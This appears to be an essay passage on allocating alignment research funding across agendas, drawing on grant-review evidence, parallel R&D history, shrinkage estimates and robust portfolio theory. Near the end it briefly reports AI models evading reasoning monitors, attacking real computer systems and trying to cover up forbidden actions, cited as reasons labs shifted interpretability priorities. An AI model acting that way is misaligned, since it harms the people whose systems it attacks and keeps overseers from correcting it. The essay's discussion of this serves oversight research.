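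The two analyses disagree less than they seem to. Leaving out the weaker scores makes any relationship harder to see, but the bigger difference is that one analysis measures average results and the other measures how well a score predicts a single grant's results. Fang and colleagues themselves estimate that each extra point goes with 9.6 fewer citations. A ten-point difference corresponds to 96 citations, about a third of the average grant's total. The score still predicts poorly how any one grant will do, because grants with the same score typically differ by hundreds of citations. Some of the 96-citation difference may arise because scientists cite more than they did in 1980 and recent grants needed better scores to get funded. The 15% estimate avoids that problem by comparing grants from the same year.

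Two smaller studies, one of about 400 grants and one of 1,492, found no relationship between scores and output. The first could easily have missed a relationship as weak as the one in the larger dataset, but the second was less likely to.

A small average advantage is useful to an agency that awards thousands of grants. Suppose it can fund half of a group of applications with scores between 0 and 20. If it follows the scores instead of choosing at random, the average score of the funded projects improves by about five points. Each point corresponds to roughly 2% more citations, so the agency gets about 10% more.

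A funder choosing between two agendas can't rely on averages in this way. If one agenda deserved three quarters of the money and the funder could tell which one 54% of the time, it should give its favourite 52%.

Each NIH committee also ranked applications only within its own subject, so the scores can't show whether experts would be right to prefer one subject to another, which is closer to the choice between interpretability and debate. The NIH studies could at least use citations as a measure of success, though a poor one. Alignment papers are cited too, but a popular technique could still fail on the first system dangerous enough for it to matter.

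### Drawing lots

If reviewers can't rank good applications reliably, they might not need to rank them. Fang and colleagues suggested that the NIH could ask reviewers only to identify the top 20%, then fund applications within that group at random or according to its own priorities. Fang and Casadevall made a longer case for such a modified lottery in *Research Funding* (2016). By then, New Zealand's Health Research Council had started using a lottery for its Explorer Grants.

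Based on the figures above, a lottery among well-scored applications would reduce citations of NIH-funded work by about 10%. It would be worthwhile if the savings to applicants and reviewers were worth more than the lost citations, or if citations mostly go to fashionable work. A lottery would also produce unusually good evidence about the effects of funding. Winners and losers would differ only by chance, so comparing their later work would show what the money achieved. After an ordinary competition, the winners may do better just because the committee chose better researchers.

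A lottery among proposals would, on average, fund each agenda in proportion to its number of acceptable proposals. If 40 are about interpretability and 10 are about debate, interpretability will get 80% of the grants on average. An alignment funder who wanted equal shares would have to hold a separate draw for each agenda. The funder would also need reviewers who could screen out bad proposals, but in the NIH data, reviewers' scores did not help to identify papers that hardly anyone would cite.

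### Many small grants or a few large ones

Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, studied 374 Canadian researchers in animal biology, chemistry, and ecology and evolution. All of them held grants from the country's main funder of natural science. Fortin and Currie modelled a researcher's scientific impact I as a function of funding F:

I = aF^b

If b is below 1, doubling a grant less than doubles the impact, and the agency gets more impact from two researchers with ordinary grants than from one with a double grant. For the number of papers in animal biology, b was 0.40, so doubling a grant would yield only 1.3 times as many papers, compared with twice as many from two ordinary grants.

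The case for small grants is weaker when impact is measured by citations. The values of b were then 0.76, 1.14 and 0.73 in the three fields, and none differed significantly from 1, the value at which grant size makes no difference.

Fortin and Currie calculated that two small grants produced 20% more highly cited articles than one large grant. The best paper from one researcher with a double grant also had 14% fewer citations, on average, than the best paper from two researchers with ordinary grants. The best-shot rule applies here because each researcher is another attempt, and researchers with the same funding varied so much that adding a second one did more for the best paper's citations than giving the first one more money.

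Alignment funders should be careful about copying these numbers. The Canadian grants paid for supplies, students and fieldwork, while universities generally paid the professors' salaries, which is part of why small grants look productive. An independent alignment researcher might have to live on the same grant, and would then get much less done.

*Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019), a wider review, supports the same conclusion. It examined 92 papers, 19 of which measured how grant size is related to scientific performance. In 17 of those, larger grants did worse, made no difference, or brought diminishing gains beyond some size. The other two found that larger grants did better but didn't check whether the advantage eventually shrinks. This result deserves some weight, although counting studies is a crude method, particularly when so many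 concern North American biomedicine.

The funding level at which returns start to diminish varied widely. At one NIH institute, a laboratory's output rose only modestly once its funding passed about $250,000 to $300,000 a year, and fell once funding passed about $750,000. At another, returns diminished only for grants above about $4.5 million in total. Aagaard and colleagues conclude that grants can be too small as well as too large. Several of the studies they reviewed favour teams of about five to eight people, a much less extreme recommendation than giving everybody a little money.

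The main arguments for concentrating funding are about equipment and talent. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) points out that science often advances through telescopes, particle accelerators and supercomputers, which small groups can't afford. Alignment experiments on the largest AI models have similar costs. The article also notes that past performance is a good predictor of future potential. Fortin and Currie likewise found that researchers who did well in one four-year period tended to do well in the next, whether or not their funding had changed. This supports choosing researchers by their record, but it doesn't imply that the best of them should get ever larger grants.

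These studies compare grants made to researchers and teams. A funder could follow their advice by making 100 modest grants and still give all of them to interpretability. The studies support an equal split between agendas only if returns from funding a whole agenda diminish in the same way as returns from funding one laboratory, which may not yet be true of the smallest agendas.

### Paying for several attempts at one goal

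When a project needs only one success, the funder can pay for several attempts at once. Economists at RAND, a research organization that advised the US Air Force, studied this strategy in the 1950s. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) favoured parallel attempts when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which design is best, and a prototype costs little compared with the whole system.

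Nelson published a worked example in 1961, which Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, sets out in full. The Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft. A prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months to build and test, and shows whether a design is good or poor. A good design, which has a probability of 0.4, needs another $50 million and 20 months. A poor one needs $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force builds n prototypes at once and finishes one aircraft, choosing a good design if it has found one. In millions of dollars, the expected cost is

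10n + 50 + 50 × 0.6ⁿ

and the expected time in months is 40 + 30 × 0.6ⁿ.

| Prototypes | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected months | Cost including $1 million per month of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| 2 | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| 3 | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| 4 | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| 5 | 103.9 | 42.3 | 146.2 |

The second prototype pays for itself even if waiting costs nothing. It costs $10 million, but it lowers the chance of being stuck with a poor design from 60% to 36%, which saves $12 million on average. If each month of waiting costs $1 million, three prototypes are best.

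The Air Force in this example splits its money equally only in the first round. With three prototypes, at least one of them good, it eventually spends $60 million on the winner and $10 million on each of the others, so the winner gets 75% of the total. The Air Force should skip the equal round and build only one prototype if each would cost more than about $19 million, even if waiting costs $1 million a month. Extra prototypes would also be a waste if test flights gave no information about a design's quality.

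Scherer objected that Nelson had ignored the option of testing designs one after another. If the Air Force builds a second prototype only when the first is poor, and a third only when the second is poor too, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million but the expected time rises to 65.7 months. This is the cheapest plan unless a month of waiting costs more than about half a million dollars. For alignment, the harm from waiting depends on how soon dangerous systems arrive, so a funder who expects them in three years has a much stronger case for parallel work than one who expects them in thirty.

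A mixture of the two methods may do better than either. In one of Scherer's calculations, each project has a 5% chance of success, and the funder wants a 95% chance of at least one success within six periods. The cheapest schedule starts 6 projects in the first period, followed by 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17, because an early success makes the later projects unnecessary. There is further reason to start with few if researchers can use what they learn from finished projects in the next ones. If researchers on different projects can help one another while they work, there is more reason to run the projects at the same time.

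### The Manhattan Project

Nelson used the American atomic bomb programme of the Second World War as an example. The project needed fissile material, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and could use either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1% of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest. Plutonium is easier to separate chemically, but it has to be made in reactors, and the first chain reaction took place only in December 1942.

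Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, reports that by 1941 scientists had identified seven ways to separate uranium. In May 1942 the project's leaders were considering five routes, each estimated to cost about $100 million. Lenfle describes all five as methods of uranium separation, but Scherer counts them as routes to fissile material in general. James Conant, one of the leaders, thought they looked equally promising but might differ in speed by six months or a year, so anyone who dropped some of them might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

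The Manhattan Project's leaders soon reduced the methods of enriching uranium to two, and developed plutonium alongside them. They cancelled the production plant for a third method, the centrifuge, in November 1942. According to Scherer, the centrifuge later became the preferred method of low-income countries, so the cancellation shows only that it wasn't going to work in time.

By the spring of 1944, neither uranium method was producing sufficiently enriched material. The first plutonium from a reactor also proved unsuitable for the favoured bomb design, a "gun" that fires one piece of fissile material at another. The gun design could still work with uranium, but the project did not have enough of it, and it had no design for the plutonium it would soon have.

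Two decisions rescued the Manhattan Project. Its leaders brought back thermal diffusion, a separation method they had passed over at the start, and used its slightly enriched uranium to feed the other plants, so three methods that had looked like rivals became successive steps in one process. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, moved most of its staff to a different bomb design, in which explosives crush a plutonium core from all sides. A small group had been working on this "implosion" design since 1943 as a backup. Both designs worked, and the United States used one against Hiroshima and the other against Nagasaki.

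The backup had received far less than an equal share of the laboratory's effort, but it had produced enough knowledge for others to build on when the favourite failed. This is a reason for an alignment funder to keep a small team on a neglected agenda, provided the funder can expand it quickly. Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory in two weeks, but independent research groups with their own funders and employers would take much longer to redirect.

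Like alignment researchers, the Manhattan Project's scientists worked under time pressure and knew very little about how much effort success would take. When General Groves, the project's director, asked how much fissile material each bomb would need, they told him their estimate might be wrong by a factor of ten. But they could measure how enriched a uranium sample was, and in July 1945 they exploded a plutonium bomb to find out whether it worked. Alignment researchers have no such test for whether a superhuman AI system will stay safe.

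Combining the uranium methods was also unusually easy, because they all produced the same substance and one plant could further enrich another's output. The project shows that parallel work can save a programme, but not how often, since it is a single case that had almost unlimited resources and is famous because it succeeded.

### The Covid-19 vaccine programme

Operation Warp Speed, the US government's 2020 vaccine programme, diversified more deliberately. Officials evaluated more than 70 candidate vaccines based on laboratory data, likely safety and effectiveness, and how easily a company could manufacture each one. The original plan was to develop two candidates on each of four technologies, according to an article by Slaoui and Hepburn quoted in gutsandgrowth's *Operation Warp Speed Strategy*.

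The programme eventually backed six candidates, two for each of three technologies. Two used mRNA, which carries instructions for making a viral protein, two delivered the instructions inside a harmless virus, and two contained the protein itself. The three technologies did not necessarily receive the same amount of money. The programme gave nothing to more than 60 other candidates it had evaluated.

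*Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the US government's audit office (GAO), reports that by January 2021 five of the six vaccine candidates had reached the final stage of human trials and regulators had authorized two, each about 95% effective. The government had committed about $13 billion. It had aimed for 300 million doses, but the companies had released 63.7 million by the end of January. GAO listed three authorized vaccines by August 2021.

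Both vaccines authorized in 2020 used mRNA. If officials had chosen only the two older technologies, the country would have waited longer for its first vaccine. Choosing only mRNA would have produced the same two early vaccines for less money, but nobody knew that in advance. All six candidates also targeted the same part of the virus, the spike protein, so the programme was less diversified than its three technologies suggest. Scientists had good reasons for choosing the spike, but if they had been wrong about it, every candidate could have failed.

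The programme kept all six candidates going much longer than Nelson's Air Force would have. Most of the companies began large-scale manufacturing before their trials had finished, at the risk of throwing the doses away. The risk was reasonable because delay was so harmful. About 449,000 Americans had died of COVID-19 by early February 2021. Extra successes were also worth more than in Nelson's example. One working vaccine might have been enough in principle, but factories could produce only a limited amount of each, so a second vaccine meant more doses.

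An alignment funder could copy the programme's structure by screening the options, grouping them by the assumption they rest on, and backing more than one in each group. The trials would be much harder to copy. Each needed 30,000 to 60,000 volunteers and compared a vaccine with a placebo, and all used similar definitions of success. Enough people caught the disease within months to show which vaccines worked.

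Without those trials, officials who had to choose one vaccine would have gained nothing from five extra candidates that looked equally promising. They would have been in the same position as the developer in an earlier example who couldn't tell which of two finished techniques worked.

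## Rules between an equal split and a bet on the favourite

In Nelson's account, the Air Force paid for several prototypes and finished one. Operation Warp Speed backed six vaccine candidates and gave nothing to more than 60 others. Both followed rules between an equal split and a bet on the favourite. Where an alignment funder should settle between those extremes depends mostly on how far it can trust its own estimates.

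### Discounting an estimate

Shrinkage pulls noisy estimates towards their average. Give the typical agenda a score of zero. Let τ be the standard deviation of the agendas' true scores, and σ the standard deviation of a judge's errors. If both follow normal distributions, the best guess at an agenda's true score is the judge's estimate multiplied by

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Research agendas could differ by large factors, so a base-10 logarithmic scale suits them. A score of 1 means ten times as good as the typical agenda, and 2 means 100 times as good. Suppose a judge gives an agenda a score of 2. If τ and σ are both 1, the multiplier is one half, so the score falls to 1 and the agenda counts as ten times as good as typical. If τ is 0.2 and σ is still 1, the multiplier is 0.04/1.04, or about 0.038, so the score falls to about 0.077 and the agenda counts as about 1.2 times as good as typical.

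Under logarithmic returns, each agenda's share is proportional to its adjusted value. On a list of ten where the other nine look typical, the standout gets 92% of the money if the funder takes the estimate at face value. With σ at 1, it gets 53% if τ is 1 and 12% if τ is 0.2.

The last two columns of this table show how much budget the cruder rules need to do as much good as the shrunken split, assuming logarithmic returns and a very long list of agendas.

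| τ | σ | Multiplier | "100 times better" counts as | Budget needed by an equal split | Budget needed by a face-value split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.04 | 1.2 times better | 1.004 times | 13 times |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 2.5 times better | 1.14 times | 8.3 times |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 10 times better | 3.8 times | 3.8 times |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 40 times better | 8.3 times | 1.14 times |

In the top row, an equal split is almost perfect and taking the judge's estimates at face value does very badly, much as DeMiguel and colleagues found with shares. In the bottom row, the results are reversed. Face-value estimates beat an equal split exactly when τ is larger than σ. An equal split does less badly on a short list, since with ten agendas it never needs more than ten times the money.

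The multiplier can be small either because the agendas are nearly alike or because they differ in ways nobody can see. With τ = 0.2 and σ = 1, the agendas are nearly alike, and even a funder who knew every true score would save only about 10% of the budget, so further evaluation is a waste. With τ = 1 and σ = 5, the multiplier is the same 0.038 and the funder should again split almost equally. But an equal split would then need about 14 times the money to match a funder who knew every true score, so better evaluation could be worth more than any grant.

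Judges also know some agendas better than others. Suppose τ is 1 and two agendas both look typical, but the judge's error is 0.5 for the familiar one and 2 for the new one. The new one's expected value is then almost five times as high, because nobody has ruled out that it is exceptional. The exact ratio depends on the tail of the assumed distribution, so it is a poor basis for a budget, but the example gives a reason not to mark agendas down for being unfamiliar.

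### How could anyone estimate τ?

Nobody can observe the true scores, but the multiplier depends only on the ratio of τ to σ. A funder can estimate that ratio by asking two experts to score the same agendas without conferring. If their errors are independent and equally large, the correlation r between their scores equals τ²/(τ² + σ²).

Rankings work too. Two such judges agree about which of two options is better with probability

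1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The researchers in Baig and colleagues' experiment agreed 53% of the time before discussion, which gives a multiplier of about 0.09. Agreement with confident researchers was 68%, which gives about 0.54. An agenda judged 100 times better would count as 1.5 times better with the lower multiplier and 12 times better with the higher one. Averaging ten independent judges raises the multiplier from 0.09 to 0.51. But experts may agree because they follow the same fashion, so all these figures are better read as upper limits.

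In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (2022), six researchers valued nine grants about four years after they were made. Most estimated each grant's value in two ways, by comparing grants in pairs and by comparing each grant with a reference item in its category. In many cases, a researcher's two 90% intervals for the same grant did not overlap, even though many of the intervals spanned about a factor of ten. Two well-calibrated intervals of that width, with independent errors, would fail to overlap only about 2% of the time, so σ was larger than the researchers thought.

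The researchers also saw big differences in value between the grants. Many put most of the value on a single grant, and one assigned 71% of the total to a grant for work at Oxford University on the global politics of AI. After an hour's discussion, their intervals mostly overlapped, but this is weak evidence of agreement because one of them ran from 0.1 to 1,000. The grants ranged from $100,000 to $1,145,000, so some of the spread in value reflects their size. An agenda also averages over many projects, which should make τ smaller for agendas than for grants unless an agenda's projects succeed or fail together.

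The largest survey is less informative about τ than its size suggests. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 experts to rate the importance and tractability of areas of AI reliability and security research, each on a five-point scale. Importance meant whether solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, and tractability meant whether $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Each area's "promise" score, out of 25, was the product of its two average ratings.

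The 105 areas on the list got about five assessments each on average. The top five scores ranged from 21.25 to 19.13. If individual ratings vary by about one point, a score based on four ratings has a standard error of about 3, so the order of those five means little. O'Brien and colleagues call the results directional. Respondents mostly rated areas they worked in, so a gap between two areas may only reflect differences between their raters. A five-point scale also can't show that one area would prevent 100 times as much harm as another if both score 5.

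A funder who can't tell which row of the table applies could use a multiplier of 0.2. With σ at 1, this rule needs about 7% more money than an equal split to get the same result if τ is 0.2. If τ is 1, an equal split needs 2.3 times as much money as this rule. Moderate shrinkage seems a better default than either extreme.

### Preparing for the worst case

An allocator who refuses to guess τ at all could prepare for the worst instead. The proof mentioned in the first section, that an investor with extreme uncertainty should split equally, is the work of Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal (2012), in *The 1/N investment strategy is optimal under high model ambiguity*. Their investor starts with a best guess at the joint distribution of losses, then considers every distribution within a distance κ of it. The distance measures how much probability someone would have to move, and how far, to turn one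 distribution into the other. The investor chooses the shares w with the lowest worst-case risk, which equals

R(w) + Cκ‖w‖

R(w) is the risk under the best guess, and C is a constant that depends on how the investor measures risk. If risk is the average loss plus a multiple of its standard deviation, ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared shares. That is 1 for a portfolio with everything in one asset and 0.5 for an equal split among four, the lowest possible value for four assets. As κ grows, the second term outweighs the investor's beliefs about particular assets. The worst distribution does the most damage to the largest holdings, so an equal split gives the best protection.

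Pflug and colleagues tried this on seven market indices with 151 weekly returns. When they measured risk by the average loss in the worst outcomes, the best portfolio became an exactly equal split at κ = 0.026. With the other measure, it quickly approached an equal split but never reached one. They say they do not recommend equal splits in general.

A forum post, *even allocation strategy under high model ambiguity*, applies the result to charity. It assumes that returns are constant or diminishing, that a gift to one charity doesn't affect what the others achieve, and that the donor is about equally uncertain about all of them. Keeping the money is then just one more option, so a highly uncertain donor should keep only 1/N of it. A reader asked why an equal split should beat picking an option at random if nobody can tell the options apart. The reason is the donor's dislike of ambiguity,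 and a donor who averages over the possible distributions has no reason to prefer the equal split. The author suspected that the reason was variance, but the term Cκ‖w‖ remains even for a donor who cares only about the average loss, for whom C is 1.

The theorem treats the result as a weighted sum, and losses can grow without limit as κ grows, but harm from AI has a ceiling because nothing is worse than certain catastrophe. If the funder takes seriously the possibility that every agenda fails, the worst case is the same for every split, so the rule gives no guidance. Research agendas also have funding thresholds, and an equal split can leave every agenda below the amount it needs.

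An equal split also requires the ignorance to be symmetric. If the distance is changed so that one option is twice as uncertain as another, shares in the limit are proportional to one over the square of the uncertainty, so the better-known option gets 80% and the other 20%. In alignment, this rule would leave the newest agendas with little funding, though advocates of breadth most want to fund them. A funder maximising expected value might give them more under the same uncertainty.

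Extreme caution can even favour concentration. Pflug and Pohl (2017), in *A Review on Ambiguity in Stochastic Portfolio Optimization*, point out that investors can often estimate each asset's own distribution accurately but remain unsure how the assets move together. In the worst case, they all fail at once. The two agendas from earlier are workable with probabilities 0.6 and 0.2, and one success is enough. If the weaker one is workable only when the stronger one is, giving all 4 units to the favourite yields a 0.589 chance of success, compared with 0.542 for an equal split. A cautious funder should therefore identify what it is uncertain about before choosing how to divide its resources.

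### Mixed rules

One compromise is to give each family of agendas an equal share and use judgement within the family. This amounts to shrinking estimates more between families than within them. Suppose τ is 0.5 both within and between families, but a judge's error is 0.5 when comparing two kinds of interpretability and 2 when comparing interpretability with theory. A claim that one option is 100 times better than another then shrinks to 10 times better within a family and 1.3 times better between families.

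The rule depends on the assumption that comparisons within a family are easier. Baig and colleagues' results lend little support to this plausible assumption, since researchers agreed with confident colleagues about as often when two proposals answered different questions as when they answered the same one. The rule's result also depends on who defines the families.

A minimum for each required part suits a funder who thinks safety has several necessary components. It works even when the funder isn't sure that a part is necessary. Suppose one part certainly is, a second is necessary with probability q, and x units give either part a success chance of 1 − e^(−x). The chance of overall success is

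(1 − e^(−x₁)) × (1 − q e^(−x₂))

and the best split satisfies x₁ − x₂ = ln(1/q). With 6 units and q = 0.1, the doubtful part should still get 1.85 units, or 31% of the budget. Giving it nothing lowers the chance of success from 0.97 to 0.90. The formula assumes that work on the second part can succeed. If it might be hopeless, its share should be smaller.

Staged funding starts with small equal grants, then drops the agendas that look weakest. With eight agendas and 24 units, a funder could spend 8 units in each of three rounds, giving one unit to each of the eight agendas, then two to each of the four that look best, then four to each of the top two. The finalists end up with 58% of the money. If the best agenda survives each cut 80% of the time, it has a 64% chance of reaching the last round, compared with 25% if the funder picked two agendas at random.

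This rule fails when the best agenda is slow to show results. If that agenda shows nothing in the first round, it survives the first cut only half the time, and the probability falls to 0.40. A funder can reduce the damage by keeping a small team on each agenda it cuts, as the Manhattan Project did with its backup bomb design.

### What advocates of breadth propose

Some advocates start from the safety plans of AI companies, which tend to assume many favourable conditions. One of them counted eight in Google's plan of April 2025. If each condition independently had a 0.9 probability of holding, all eight would hold 43% of the time. Adding a second plan with eight separate conditions would raise the chance that at least one plan works to 68%. These advocates propose plans with fallbacks at every level, so that if one action's assumption fails, another action can compensate. This argument supports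 giving each fallback the minimum funding it needs to work, which may be much less than the main plan gets.

Others argue that when money was scarce, the main danger was paying for the wrong work, but as funding grows it becomes leaving out good work that grantmakers don't know how to evaluate. They suggest giving small budgets to many independent grantmakers, reviewing the projects after six to twelve months, and expanding those that do unexpectedly well. For agendas where one success is enough, the arithmetic also favours spreading money more evenly as the budget grows, because the amount by which the favourite's funding exceeds the runner-up's stays the same. But the proposal includes funding approaches that current grantmakers can't assess in advance, and somebody would still have to assess them at the review.

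An older suggestion is a tournament in which one researcher defends a proposal, another tries to break it, and a judge decides who advances. This is a form of staged funding that uses criticism instead of test results. The tournament's advocate also warned that a broad first look works best for people with good intuitions, and that novices may learn more by studying almost any one topic in depth.

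In all these proposals, breadth means having more options and fallbacks, with unequal funding once evidence comes in. O'Brien and colleagues instead recommend matching the work to the size of the budget. For less than $10 million over two years, they suggest independent tests for dangerous capabilities, tools for overseeing AI systems and testbeds for groups of agents. They found eight areas, in security engineering and in understanding models deeply, that experts rated highly important but not tractable at that scale. These areas probably need larger programmes lasting several years. An equal split of a small budget would give them too little money to make progress.

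### What funders and laboratories do

Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, uses a mixed rule at the top level. It keeps separate portfolios for causes such as global health and catastrophic risks, so that one estimate of which cause matters most doesn't determine all of its funding. Within AI safety, its criterion has been closer to expected value. When it invited proposals for measuring what language models can do, a member of the team acknowledged that such work might speed up AI development, but the team went ahead because it expected the benefits to outweigh that harm. A test like this can settle whether to fund an area, but not how much money the area should get.

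Laboratories have been concentrating their effort on fewer agendas. By December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had dropped full reverse-engineering in favour of problems with measurable feedback. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends a staged rule for work within the new programme: explore freely for a fixed time, then check the result on a proxy task, and try simple methods before building complicated ones. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* estimates that 30 to 60 full-time researchers work in this pragmatic style.

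Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar move a year later. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team's main goal had been to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now prioritizes work that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some basic science of how models think and generalize.

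Part of the reason is that developers have relied on reading the reasoning that models write out, and this method is getting weaker. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Lindsey also cites the need to investigate incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. These reasons don't depend on a new estimate of whether full understanding is possible. Monitoring a model's internal activity became more valuable because other protections got worse, which is a good reason to move people even for a funder who is poor at estimating every agenda's promise.

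*the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues against the move. It argues that interpretability methods take more resources than examining a model's outputs, and that judging them against those less demanding methods keeps whatever wins the comparison, whether or not it helped anyone understand the model. Staged funding has the same weakness, because it can cut agendas that are slow to show results, and here the slow agenda is understanding the model.

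The outlook for that slow agenda may also be changing. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that Cammarata calls a working hypothesis, argues that researchers misread the classic evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Almost no neurons made sense in the last layer of one old image model, but with ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99% to 100% of them do. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, so he has a stake in the answer. If he is right, two leading teams turned away from full understanding just as it was becoming easier. Disagreement this wide about a single well-studied agenda suggests that σ is large, and a large σ is a reason to shrink an agenda slowly.

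One team can reasonably specialize if others cover what it drops. After Google DeepMind's change, some researchers welcomed OpenAI's pursuit of a complementary approach, since everyone gains as long as both companies publish. Anthropic's change reduces that coverage. An outside funder who wants to fill the gap needs to know what the companies are spending, but must now guess much of this from publications and headcounts. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate computing power, and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. Similar figures for each safety agenda would let a small funder support the agendas that receive the least overall, instead of splitting its own money equally and hoping that the companies cover the rest.
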